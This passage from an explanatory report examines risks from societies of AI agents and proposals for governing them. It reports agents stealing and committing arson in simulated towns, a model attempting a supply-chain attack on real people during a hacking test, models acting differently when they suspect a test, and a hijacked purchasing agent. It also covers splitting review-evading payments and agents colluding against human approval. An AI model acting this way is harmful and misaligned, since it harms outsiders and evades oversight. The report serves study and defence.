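Reid and colleagues identify several conditions that would make agents on the open internet harder to govern. *Persistent* agents stay active after a task ends and can accumulate money, information and reputation. Agents can also change the directories and tools that others rely on, including the systems for checking who is trustworthy. They often can't tell whom they are dealing with, and no authority can set rules for all of them or shut them all down.

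Under those conditions, an informal norm could outlast the agents that started it. Suppose 1,000 agents use one format for contacting each other, which is worth 2 units per successful contact. A better format is worth 3, but an agent can use only one format, and both sides must use the same one. If a share *x* of the others has switched, switching pays when

3*x* > 2(1 − *x*), or *x* > 0.4.

About 400 agents therefore have to switch to the better format before the next one gains by switching too. A company that owned all 1,000 could order the change. If they belong to hundreds of owners who don't know each other, the worse format could last indefinitely without any punishment. A format that people can't read could last in the same way.

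Reid and colleagues stress that nobody has yet observed agents capturing or rewriting their shared infrastructure at scale, but nobody is well placed to observe it. Researchers could download Moltbook's public posts but not the private messages between its agents. No single platform handles most of the traffic on the open internet, and tools for monitoring a whole population of agents don't yet exist. The lack of evidence for enforcement by agents is therefore fairly informative about Moltbook's public forums, but much less informative about dealings between agents elsewhere.

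## Are these risks speculation, or are there early warnings?

Nobody has yet found AI agents running their own enforcement institution outside a laboratory. People disagree about whether the dangers are speculation or the experiments are early signs of them, partly because they treat three claims as one: that lasting societies of AI agents will exist, that they will enforce rules of their own, and that this will harm people on a large scale. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

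### Three claims

The case that agent societies will exist is fairly strong. Companies have the hardware to run tens of millions of agents, and banks already process payments that agents make. In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues described groups of advanced agents as still relatively rare, but some were already trading million-dollar assets or recommending actions to military commanders. Repeated dealings between agents with different owners are still scarce. Businesses could keep them scarce by not letting their agents deal with strangers, though they might lose customers to competitors that allowed it.

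There is much less evidence that agents will enforce rules of their own. In experiments they readily write laws but seldom give up anything to punish a cheat. However, people could set up enforcement deliberately. The owner of a marketplace could create a register of contract-breakers run entirely by AI agents, much as Rehm's software carried out every law that the fishing agents passed. One company's decision could therefore lead to agents enforcing their own rules, and experiments on what agents do spontaneously would not have predicted it.

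The claim about large-scale harm rests on game theory, which shows that punishment can keep a bad rule in place, and on comparisons with human institutions. No real case supports it. German petrol stations, where pricing programs may have punished price cuts at drivers' expense, come closest to illustrating all three claims on a small scale.

Some evidence that AI agents are dangerous has little bearing on whether agents' own rules will hurt people. The Flash Crash involved no punishment, and people could lose their jobs to agents that never dealt with one another.

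### What researchers call speculative

Hammond and colleagues wrote that discussions of emergent phenomena among advanced agents are "necessarily quite speculative", because these are hard to identify in theory and in practice. The remark applies only to emergent agency, the one risk factor for which they had no case study. They tied the others to case studies from real events, earlier research or new experiments.

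Hammond and colleagues knew of simple robots, modelled on termites, that built large structures without central control. But they knew of no collective agency among advanced agents, such as those based on language models, and of none that posed an obvious risk. They also did not count an experiment by Jones and colleagues, in which an attacker split a hacking task between a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker model with fewer restrictions. They treat this as an accumulation of abilities, not emergent behaviour, and the goal came from the attacker rather than the models.

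Since then, OpenAI has described agents that pooled their discoveries and rebuilt a communication channel they had lost. This is closer to the missing case study. But each agent could have had a use for the channel in its own assigned task, so the episode can be explained without a goal that only the group had.

The Google DeepMind paper on patchwork AGI also describes a future network of agents. Nobody can observe that network yet, but researchers can already test parts of the argument, such as the claim that specialised agents will stay cheaper than general ones.

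### What a simulated town can show

Much of the alarm comes from Emergence World, the simulated towns where agents stole, fought and burned buildings. In Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*, Emergence World's makers say such a test is the best way to find out how AI can behave in the real world. They also say the models turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. The town of Grok agents doesn't fit that explanation well, since all 183 of its crimes happened within four days.

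There are simpler explanations for the agents' crimes. The designers gave the agents tools for committing crimes and some encouragement to use them. Akkil and colleagues used each company's cheaper models to save money, and warn that the flagship models might behave differently. Hyland-Wood and colleagues, who rebuilt the town, regard the attempted crimes as moves in a game, not as a failure of the model. Most crimes in their version were intimidation, the mildest kind available, and they say their results provide little evidence about harm in the real world.

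The models' training data may also have influenced how the agents behaved. It includes stories about lawless towns and rebellious machines, and an agent in a similar setting may continue the story. James He, a behavioural scientist interviewed in Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), adds that models learn from the internet, where people treat each other differently from how they do in person. But all the models were probably trained on much the same stories, so the stories can't easily explain why the models differed. An agent in the role of risk researcher broke the law in 3.6% of its actions when it ran on Grok in the all-Grok town, and in 0.07% when it ran on Claude in the mixed town.

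Agents also talked about misconduct much more than they carried it out. Akkil and colleagues had a language model search the logs for deception, then checked the results against records of payments and votes. Outside the Claude town, this check confirmed only 21 of the model's 52 flags. Some of the false alarms were truthful reports of another agent's crime. Grok's agents made about 25 offers to buy votes, but the records for all five towns show only two such trades and no completed bribes. In one of the two trades, the recipient returned the money.

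A single run can also mislead. Akkil and colleagues published one run per town and describe their observations as illustrations, not causal claims. Hyland-Wood and colleagues published every run and found large variation between runs with identical rules. With only three or five runs per set-up, they did no significance tests, and they acknowledge that different runs could have changed the results that were close.

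### The experimenter's rules

The rules an experimenter chooses can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) gave eight agents the same small market and changed only the trading rules. Four buyers valued one unit of a good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. The best possible outcome is three trades that create 70, 45 and 5 units of value, or 120 in total. The table shows the percentage of that value the agents achieved.

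| How agents trade | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sealed offers, matched centrally | 92.3 | 98.2 | 63.8 | 100.0 | 88.6 |
| Agents arrive one by one and accept or post offers | 80.4 | 89.1 | 81.4 | 35.2 | 71.5 |
| Sellers post prices, buyers choose | 68.2 | 74.8 | 54.8 | 68.2 | 66.5 |
| Buyers post prices, sellers choose | 68.0 | 85.8 | 51.1 | 59.8 | 66.2 |
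| Random pairs make one proposal each | 54.4 | 57.1 | 33.2 | 81.0 | 56.4 |

The average result varied by 32 percentage points between the best and worst rules, and by 24 points between the best and worst models. If the agents had been tested only with sealed offers, Gemini would have looked like the best trader and Claude the worst, but when agents arrived one by one, Gemini came last and Claude second. The rules also affected how buyers and sellers split the gains. Buyers received 84% when sellers posted the prices, but 14% when buyers did.

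All five towns in Emergence World had the same voting rule and no penalties, so other rules might have changed which models did well. Chupilkin's market was small and lasted only five rounds. Economists already knew that people also trade differently under different rules, so this sensitivity doesn't make simulations useless. But a result from one set of rules needs checking under others before anyone treats it as a warning about agents in general.

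### Agents that suspect a test

Newer models often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases in an alignment evaluation.

Anthropic's audit examined whether the model's suspicion that it was being tested affected its choices. Investigators used tools that read the model's internal states, and another model scored the evidence. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, LessWrong, 2026) reports that suspicion shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for the earlier Opus 5. Cheema also notes that Anthropic says little about how the model's behaviour changed.

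A simulated society would look safer than a real one if its models behave better when they suspect a test. But models that treat the simulation as a game might behave worse there than they would in reality. Researchers can't correct for these effects without knowing which is stronger.

An incident in July 2026 casts doubt on the idea that agents misbehave in simulations only because nothing is at stake. During a hacking test at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they trust, on real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an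 attack would harm real people. Tests of models from other companies gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity. All these incidents happened in hacking tests, so they aren't direct evidence about societies of agents. But they make it harder to dismiss what agents did in the simulated towns just because the towns weren't real.

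### Why the experiments might be warnings

Different research teams, using different models, have found that groups of agents behave in ways that tests of single agents would not reveal. Groups come to prefer one convention even when the individual agents have no preference, and agents that rarely cheat alone often copy a teammate's cheating.

A second team, Hyland-Wood and colleagues, confirmed that their version of the Emergence World town reproduced the original results, including the violence, although they had to use a different Grok model because the first was no longer available. But Anchor, the main offender in their version, committed only 3 of 237 crimes in the original mixed town, where it ran on Gemini and took roughly 500 actions. So the same profile can be violent with one model and fairly peaceful with another.

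Akkil and colleagues emphasise that agents changed when they lived with other models, and conclude that a model tested alone may be unsafe in a mixed group. But the biggest change they measured was a fall in Grok's crime rate. Akkil told Shaastra that an agent that receives a hug tends to hug others in the next hour, and that crime spreads in a similar way. These findings are a good reason to test agents in groups, but mixing models isn't necessarily dangerous.

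The towns' crime totals diverged within the first week of the 15 days, and Akkil and colleagues suggest that early data could predict how an agent society will turn out. Such predictions would help a company that runs agents and can stop them. But they would warn only about the same group of agents a week later, not about harm to people elsewhere.

Even this kind of prediction could go wrong. Crime in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have started to restrain themselves, but seven of the ten died during the run, which left fewer to commit crimes.

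*AGI-Complete Evaluation*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives a reason not to wait for a real disaster. Restaurants could take bookings by phone without charging for cancellations because calling many restaurants was a nuisance. Suppose a diner's AI assistant now books many restaurants and later cancels all but one. Restaurants can cope with one diner doing this, but if everyone does it, they have to charge for cancellations or stop taking phone bookings. Such changes can be rapid because each person who adopts the trick gives others more reason to do the same. According to the talk, they will probably take months or a few years.

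For example, if 1% of diners used such assistants and the number doubled every month, the share would be 16% after four months and 64% after six. Even then, restaurants could respond by introducing a fee. People would have far fewer options against an enforcement institution that punished every attempt to change it, so early action would be more valuable in that case. But a harm isn't likely just because it would be irreversible. People can imagine an irreversible disaster from almost any technology, so this argument still needs present evidence that the danger is real.

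### Four tests of an early warning

An early warning is a present, smaller observation that gives evidence of a later, larger harm because the same mechanism is at work. Four questions help to decide whether a finding qualifies:

- Does the same mechanism cause the finding and the feared harm? A town that dies out because its agents forget to recharge says little about agents that punish people.
- Have independent teams found the same thing, preferably with other models and rules?
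- Is there a known trend as models become more capable? A problem that better models no longer have is less worrying than one that grows.
- Does the effect survive in realistic settings, where agents do real work and no designer hands them the means to misbehave?

| Finding | Same mechanism? | Replicated? | Trend with capability? | Survives in realistic settings? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
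| Pricing programs keep prices high | Yes, at a small scale | Yes | Unclear: language models need less practice but may obey a ban | Probably, at German petrol stations |
| Groups settle on conventions | Partly: nobody punishes a breach | Yes | Unknown | Partly, in the AI Village |
| Agents copy an accepted cheat | Partly: approval outweighs the written rule | Partly | Mixed | Partly: ordinary programming, but a deliberately faulty test |
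| Agents change in mixed groups | Unclear: retaliation may explain some of it | Not yet | Unknown | Unknown |
| Towns become violent or die out | Weakly: no working enforcement | Partly, for Grok | Unknown | No evidence |
| Voters accept exile if it comes later | Partly: the law affects no outsiders | Eight models, but one researcher | Unknown | Unknown |
| Agents keep reporting to a dishonest enforcer | Yes | Not yet | Unknown | Unknown |
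| Agents complain about spam | Weakly: complaints had no visible effect | Not yet | Unknown | Yes, on Moltbook |

The pricing programs are the best candidate for an early warning. In simulated markets, they punished price cuts that would have benefited customers, so this enforcement harmed people outside the group, though only through higher prices. A much larger harm would also require that people depended on the agents and could not overrule them, and the pricing studies provide no evidence of either.

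The dishonest enforcer's behavior closely resembles the institutional capture that people fear, but the result comes from a few short runs with one model. Other teams could repeat the experiment fairly cheaply, and could add a competing enforcer to see whether the agents would leave the dishonest one.

The largest gap in the evidence is how results change with model capability. Most experiments compare models from different companies, and those models differ in much more than capability. Even within one company the pattern can be unclear, as it was for the OpenAI models in Vaid's tests. To find a trend, researchers would have to run the same experiment, with the same rules, several times on each of one company's successive models.

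*AGI-Complete Evaluation* recommends simulating societies because the simulations should improve as the agents do. But newer Claude models are more aware of being tested, and AISI finds that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Better models could therefore make simulated societies more realistic but also make their results harder to interpret.

Experiments are also difficult to make both realistic and controlled. The AI Village's agents use the real internet, but its co-founder Adam Binksmith told Shaastra that the project is more like an ecosystem for an anthropologist to study. Emergence World starts every town from the same conditions, but the towns are artificial. Hammond and colleagues add that experiments with many copies of advanced models are expensive. They still recommend running them, starting with weaker models or smaller groups, because so little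 is known about emergent agency.

### How official bodies classify the risk

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, distinguishes AI incidents from AI hazards in *Name it to tame it*. It defines an incident as an event in which an AI system leads to actual harm, including injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

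The OECD's public monitor lists the Emergence World experiment as an incident twice. The experiment doesn't seem to meet the definition of an incident, because no person was hurt and no real building burned. One entry, *Grok AI Causes Total Societal Collapse in Simulation*, gives the type of harm as "Physical (death)". It also says that Gemini's agents maintained order, although they committed 683 crimes. The other entry, *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026), counts simulated arson and theft as harm to "virtual communities and property".

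These labels are not expert judgements. AI generated the text of both entries, and the site says that they don't represent the OECD's official views. An early-2025 version of the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process. GPT-4o mini removed news events that seemed irrelevant, and GPT-4o checked whether the rest were incidents or hazards. If articles about the same event received different labels, the event was given the most common one.

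"Hazard" would be easier to defend as a label, but someone would still have to explain how a simulated crime could plausibly lead to a real injury. One entry suggests that military use of such agents could hurt people, without explaining how.

Definitions of "incident" also vary, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that there was no consensus as of July 2025. Its definition covers real-world harm and near misses, meaning events that could have caused harm but did not. By that standard, Claude's access to real outside systems would count as an incident, but the deaths in the simulated town would not.

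*Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* explains that the OECD's monitor relies on media reports. The monitor could therefore easily miss a case of harmful enforcement. If purchasing agents wrongly listed a small supplier as a cheat, the supplier might notice only that its orders had stopped.

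## What could keep a society of AI agents answerable to people?

If purchasing agents wrongly list a supplier as a cheat, the supplier needs to find out who listed it, get the listing reversed and recover its losses. Courts offer little help when the agents' owners are unknown. Researchers have proposed several systems that people could build now, while most agents still work inside a single company. Most of these systems put controls around the agents, so that safety doesn't depend only on their training.

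### Infrastructure for agents

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares AI safety with road safety. Training an agent to behave well is like teaching people to drive, but roads also need traffic lights and speed cameras, which work no matter who is driving. The equivalent for agents is *agent infrastructure*, meaning technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents. Its functions are to link actions to an agent and the people behind it, shape how agents interact, and detect and repair harm.

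A hypothetical purchase shows how these work together. A hotel's agent usually orders 200 towels at $6 each. One day it reads a wholesaler's catalogue containing hidden instructions for visiting agents to order 2,000, and it places the $12,000 order.

Before the two agents deal, each presents an ID unique to that running copy. *Identity binding* links the ID to a legal person, here the hotel or the wholesaler. An intermediary can keep the person's name private and release it only for legal action. The ID also carries certificates, which are checkable claims about the agent, for example that the hotel's agent may spend up to $15,000 without approval.

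The agents then agree terms. An escrow service holds the hotel's money until the hotel accepts the goods. The contract cancels the sale if an independent examiner finds that one agent hijacked the other, a condition that Chan and colleagues suggest. The hotel's manager gets a warning about the size of the order from an *oversight layer*, which is software that flags unusual actions so that a person can stop them. The manager, who gets fifty warnings a day, ignores this one.

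When 2,000 towels arrive, the manager files an incident report with both IDs. Two other hotels have reported the same wholesaler. The examiner finds the hidden text in the logs and orders a *rollback*, which undoes the agents' actions. The escrow service returns the $12,000, the wholesaler takes back the towels, and the certifier revokes the wholesaler's certificate.

Each part can fail. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often did no checks, and a 2009 study found that the sites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than others. Rollbacks can't undo a physical injury. Easy rollbacks would also give the hotel less reason to watch its agent, so Chan and colleagues suggest charging for them like insurance, with premiums and deductibles. Agents could also flood the reporting system with convincing false complaints.

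Some of these measures are also harder to get adopted than others. A company benefits from an oversight layer even if nobody else has one, but an ID is useless until others recognise it, and a dominant company could refuse to recognise its rivals' IDs. Once everyone uses a weak standard, replacing it is slow. Internet routing still largely relies on networks' unverified claims about which destinations they can reach. This allowed a Pakistani internet provider to accidentally take YouTube down worldwide in 2008 while trying to block it in Pakistan. Networks have been slow to adopt a version that verifies these claims.

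### Four layers of defence

The Google DeepMind researchers who described patchwork AGI want to build safety into the markets where agents trade. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers:

- Market design sets the rules of trade and limits what agents can reach.
- Baseline agent safety requires each agent to pass tests before entry and to have a reliable off switch.
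- Monitoring and oversight uses people and software to look for dangerous patterns across the whole market.
- Regulation adds legal liability, insurance, limits on power and international agreements.

Several layers help only if they fail for different reasons. If four layers each miss one dangerous event in ten, independently of one another, only one in 10,000 gets past all of them. But layers that rely on the same AI model could share its blind spot and all miss the same one in ten.

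The first task of market design is to insulate the agent market from the outside world, which is difficult because of what Tomašev and colleagues at DeepMind call the *leakage problem*. An agent market is valuable only because agents can move money, run code and send messages that affect the world outside, but every channel that allows this could also let out a dangerous capability or a financial crash. The group therefore proposes defining and monitoring every channel, supplying outside data through approved gateways, and having a person approve outputs before they affect real systems.

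Human approval soon becomes a bottleneck. If agents attempt 10,000 payments an hour and each takes 30 seconds to review, checking them all would take 84 reviewers. The market could send only payments above $10,000 to a person, but an agent could then split a large payment into smaller ones to avoid review. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving agents a separate currency to partly insulate the human economy from theirs. People could then supervise the exchange of that currency for ordinary money.

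*Circuit breakers* slow or stop trading automatically when something looks wrong, such as a sudden rise in transactions or one group taking most of the computing power. The mildest response raises fees or limits how often particular agents can act, and the strongest pauses all non-essential activity. Agents that know the thresholds could stay just below them, so Tomašev and colleagues would keep the thresholds hidden and change them over time.

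Reputation would determine which agents get important work. But *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) points out that an agent with high ratings on easy tasks may fail on hard ones. A dishonest agent could also do a thousand $5 jobs well and then cheat on one worth $50,000. The DeepMind proposal adds a deposit, which an agent loses if an independent AI overseer finds that the agent acted maliciously or negligently. A deposit that grows with the value of the job would discourage cheating on the $50,000 job, but would also keep out honest newcomers with little money.

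The DeepMind group would also stop any agent, owner or group from accumulating an outsized share of power and computing resources, because one that did could resist correction. Identity binding makes it easy to add up one owner's holdings. It helps much less with a coalition of agents that belong to different owners, because no register lists the coalition.

Safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so careless competitors may undercut it. Tomašev and colleagues want buyers to be able to tell which agents are safer and pay more for them. They acknowledge that many of their measures are not fully developed.

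### A public graph of sanctions

*Institutional AI* (January 2026) takes up DeepMind's call for working designs. Its *governance graph* (*Q*, *E*, δ) is a public map of the standings an agent can have (*Q*), the permitted moves between them (*E*), and the rule that determines an agent's next standing from its present one and its observed actions (δ). In one version, the standings run from active to warning, fined and suspended, and an agent can return to active from any of the last three.

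A machine-readable document, the *manifest*, lists what counts as a breach. While the agents run, one program, the *oracle*, compares their logs and messages with the manifest, and another, the *controller*, applies the sanctions. Neither program needs information about an agent's internal workings. In the Cournot market described earlier, penalties of this kind reduced collusion, while a written ban had little effect.

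The simplest graph has two standings, active and suspended, and about three settings. It gives the same suspension for a minor pricing error as for a cartel, so cautious agents may avoid legitimate competition, while bold ones may accept suspension as a routine part of business. The version with four standings can distinguish these cases, but it has at least 18 settings, any of which could be set wrongly.

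The main theoretical argument is that checking the graph scales better than checking the agents. Two agents that are safe separately may be unsafe together, so checking a population means checking every pair. *N* agents form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so a thousand agents form 499,500. The designers check the graph once, however many agents there are, and then only need to track each agent's standing.

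This overstates the saving. Whether the penalties deter agents depends on how much they gain from a breach and how likely they are to be caught, and both depend on which agents are present. Ten new agents might find a way to collude that the oracle can't detect, and the designers would then have to check the graph again.

The two proposals also conflict, because the governance graph is public while DeepMind's triggers are secret. Agents need to know the rules to obey them, but knowing how violations are detected would help them avoid being caught. Tax authorities publish the law but don't reveal which returns they will audit. A market for agents could do the same, provided that anyone it punished could see the evidence and appeal.

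### Agents that can read the local rules

A manifest covers only the breaches that somebody thought to list, and nobody can write instructions in advance for every case. For example, while a retailer's agent is choosing suppliers, a local official might message it to urge it to drop a supplier that opposed the official's re-election. Another supplier might offer to pay money into the agent's own digital wallet.

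Since 2025 Hadfield has argued that agents therefore need *normative competence*, the ability to notice sanctions, work out which behaviour caused them and adjust. A competent agent would also know which authority to ask when a rule is unclear. Hadfield wants agents to help enforce rules too, for instance by refusing to deal with companies that ignore court orders. Otherwise, as agents replace human buyers, companies would have less reason to obey the law.

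Agents would also need someone to answer their questions while they work. Hadfield proposes *model specification institutions*, bodies whose members are chosen through democratic procedures, much as the law governs how courts select juries. Such a body would write standards, produce example judgments for training, and answer agents' questions. In the retailer's case, a trade association could set up a body that forbids agents to give in to political pressure. If the official instead accused the supplier of unfair labour practices, the agent could consult a human jury or a model that predicts the jury's decision. Regularly putting real cases to human juries would keep the predictions accurate.

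An agent that is good at predicting punishment is also good at finding breaches that nobody will punish. Hadfield therefore separates competence from *normative compliance*, which counts an agent's punishable actions whether or not anyone notices them. Measuring compliance requires an observer who sees everything. That is realistic only in a test, and newer models often identify a situation as a possible test. An agent also can't avoid every breach if it can learn some rules only by breaking them.

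Existing law could provide a minimum standard. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents should follow rules made by legitimate public institutions, even where those rules technically bind only people. For example, an agent that sells products would avoid fraud. This would reduce reliance on standards that AI companies write for themselves. But an agent's server, developer, user and victim may be in four different countries, and the paper leaves open whose law applies and who should decide.

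### Who watches the enforcer?

Every proposal so far gives power to a new party, such as a certifier, an AI judge or a jury. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that powerful people, or the network of agents itself, could capture the central bodies and use them as weapons. They call for ways to keep the governors accountable but don't offer a design.

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) defines capture as a gap between what an enforcer's mandate requires and what the enforcer does, which independent auditors can measure. Suppose a register of cheats is meant to treat everyone alike, but for the same conduct it lists 2% of its owner's agents and 8% of a competitor's. An auditor who checks 50 cases from each group should expect to find one listing in the first and four in the second, a difference that could easily be chance. With 400 cases from each, the expected numbers are eight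 and 32, and a fair register would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand audits. The method fails if whoever runs the register chooses which cases the auditor sees, or if the mandate is vague enough to justify any listing.

A single public authority can set one clear standard, which effective punishment needs, according to Hadfield's theory. Voters and courts can correct it, and it can give rights to people who don't use agents. But whoever captures it controls everything, and its power usually ends at the national border.

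Competing private enforcers avoid that concentration. In a *regulatory market*, the government sets safety goals and licenses private auditors and insurers, which compete to check that agents meet those goals. Customers can leave a corrupt enforcer, and the government can withdraw its licence. However, the companies under inspection pay the inspectors and may choose the most lenient, as TRUSTe's history suggests. Insurers have a better incentive than certifiers because they lose money when an agent they approved causes harm, but only if somebody traces the harm to that agent.

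The remaining option is a record that every party can check. In the simulated town, a dishonest host could no longer get innocent agents punished once each organisation checked the shared record for itself. *Proof of Execution* (2026) requires such a record to show that someone authorised each step, that the agent stayed within policy and that lasting changes matched permitted actions, and to let others reconstruct the whole sequence. Ordinary software logs help programmers find faults but don't prove authorisation.

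A tamper-proof record can still contain a lie from the start, and an enforcer that trusts the record will act on that lie, as one guard in Abdullah X's tests did with relabelled files. A record also doesn't give anyone the power to order a refund, and making it public may expose private business.

| Problem | Single public authority | Competing private enforcers | Records everyone can check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
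| Capture | Affects everyone, though voters and courts may correct it | Customers can leave, but may prefer a lenient enforcer | Nobody controls the record, but people can enter false data |
| Carelessness | Hard to notice without a rival to compare | Fees continue until someone traces harm to the enforcer | Errors stay visible until somebody acts on them |
| Conflicting rules | One standard within its borders | Several standards, so sanctions weaken | Parties agree on the facts but not on the rule |
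| Too many cases | Long delays, or AI judges | AI judges, because they cost less | Only software can read everything |
| Harm to outsiders | Can give them a right of appeal | Earns nothing from protecting them | Outsiders need access and expertise |

These approaches have different enough weaknesses that combining them would be better than relying on any one. A public body could set the standard and hear appeals, licensed companies could look for breaches, and shared records could let outsiders check both. The order in which oversight bodies are set up also matters. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* aims to work out which ones must exist before each new one starts, so that someone is always supervising the agents and in a position to detect capture.

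Money limits how much of this people can do themselves. The same paper provisionally caps the cost of governance at 5% of transaction value. For the hotel's usual $1,200 order, that is $60, enough for two hours of a reviewer's time at $30 an hour. For a $2 sale of information, it is ten cents, which pays for 12 seconds. Software will have to settle most small disputes, and people can check only a sample of its decisions.

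Adding more watchers always leaves the last one unwatched. In human societies, the final check is that officials and citizens can refuse to cooperate, but the agents in the simulated town kept taking their complaints to the dishonest host. It would be safer for people to keep the power to replace an enforcer and to cut off the payments and computers it depends on.

### Could agents turn these institutions against people?

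Tools that help agents cooperate could also help them cooperate against people. Chan and colleagues warn that agents' improved cooperation may harm anyone outside the group, including people who are less able to use the same tools. One tool they discuss is the assurance contract, under which each party pays only if enough others do. Agents could use one to fund a campaign against human approval of their payments, and none would risk anything unless the plan had enough support. If the pledges stayed secret until then, recruiting for a plot would also be less dangerous, which would weaken the protection Grace relied on.

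One reply is that agents will get these tools anyway, since companies have already released standards for agents to message and pay each other. Public versions would at least make the organising easier to see. Chan and colleagues also propose separate channels for agents' traffic, which a service could shut down in an emergency without cutting off people's access. A shutdown would affect only agents that use those channels. The AI Village's agents have already written their own conventions for contacting others, and more capable agents could presumably do much more.

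Governments and companies could also put oversight layers and rollbacks in place before expanding commitment devices, because oversight layers and rollbacks are useful immediately, whereas commitment devices matter mostly once agents can negotiate complex agreements. Courts could refuse to enforce any agreement between agents that prevents people from correcting them or switching them off. Wherever agents vote or give ratings, the system could count owners instead of agents, so that someone with a thousand copies of an agent gets one vote.

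### What governments have adopted

Official work on agents has concentrated on identity, security and record-keeping. In February 2026 the US standards agency NIST launched an initiative on agents' identity, security and ability to work together, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury describes the next steps as listening sessions with the finance, health and education sectors and a concept paper on how to identify agents and authorise what they do, so NIST was still consulting in spring 2026.

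Financial supervisors have been more specific. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, added a section on generative AI to the annual report it released in December 2025. *Proof of Execution* notes that this was the first edition to discuss supervision, record-keeping, testing and monitoring for agents that carry out multi-step tasks.

Singapore has a model governance framework for AI agents. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI apply to AI more generally, and the Act requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system. Ruan examined these three, NIST's initiative and a set of risk-management standards from Berkeley. He considers the five broadly adequate for agents inside one organisation, but argues that even together they would not govern agents that meet across the internet, partly because some provisions assume a single jurisdiction or a fixed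 human owner.

None of these measures creates a register, court or classification body for disputes between agents, though some older law helps. US federal law lets cardholders dispute fraudulent charges, so an American whose agent pays by credit card has a kind of rollback, but someone whose agent pays in a new digital currency may have none.

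## How should such distant risks be ranked against others?

Registers, audits and appeals for AI agents would use money and skilled people that could go to other problems. Nobody can measure how likely a harmful society of agents is, or how likely many other risks are, but funders still have to choose between them. Many start by considering how large a problem is, how much progress is possible and how few people are already working on it.

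### The three factors

The funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, created the *importance, tractability and neglectedness* framework, and the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours developed a more precise version. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* starts from what a donor wants to know, which is how much good one more dollar would do. This is hard to estimate directly, so the charity splits it into three parts:

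- *Importance* is the good done for each 1% of the problem that people solve.
- *Tractability* is the percentage of the problem that people solve for each 1% increase in resources.
- *Neglectedness* is the percentage by which one extra dollar increases those resources.

Multiplying the three gives

Distant risks can be ranked against others by how much good an extra dollar would do. This is the product of three factors: the good done per percent of the problem solved, the percent of the problem solved per percent increase in resources, and the percent increase in resources per extra dollar.

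The two percentages each appear once above a line and once below, so they cancel.

Neglectedness matters because people tend to take the best opportunities first, so each further dollar usually achieves less. According to Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection*, cancer causes about eight times as many deaths as tuberculosis but gets roughly 100 times as much research money, or about 12 times as much per death.

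### A worked ranking

Suppose two possible disasters would each destroy 1,000,000 units of value. All the numbers in this example are invented. Risk A is well known, has a probability of 10%, and already receives $1 billion a year. Risk B is a harmful society of AI agents. It has a probability of 0.5% and receives $10 million a year. For either risk, increasing spending by 1% cuts the probability by 0.1% of its current value.

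An extra $1 million raises spending on A by 0.1%, which cuts the risk by a relative 0.01%, from 10% to 9.999%. The same money raises spending on B by 10%, which cuts the risk by a relative 1%, from 0.5% to 0.495%.

| | Risk A at 10% | Risk B at 0.5% | Risk B at 0.05% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Importance (units of good per 1% solved) | 1,000 | 50 | 5 |
| Tractability (% solved per 1% more spending) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
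| Neglectedness (% more spending per extra $1 million) | 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| Good done by an extra $1 million | 10 | 50 | 5 |

If B's probability is 0.5%, it is 20 times less likely than A, but money spent on it does five times as much good because B gets only a hundredth of A's funding. If the probability is 0.05%, money does half as much good on B as on A. Money does equal good on both at 0.1%, and no experiment with AI agents has shown whether the real probability is above or below that figure. Researchers can test whether agents keep reporting to a dishonest enforcer, but the probability of disaster also depends on what companies build and whether governments could overrule it.

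80,000 Hours would consider even the fivefold lead close. It scores problems on a scale where two points represent a factor of ten, and it is reasonably confident only about gaps of at least four points, or a factor of 100. A factor of five is about 1.4 points.

B's lead would also shrink as its funding grew. If spending on B rose to $50 million a year, an extra million would increase it by only 2%, and B would do no better than A. The framework ranks uses of the next dollar, so B could deserve the next few million without deserving as much as A in total.

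### How much should neglect count?

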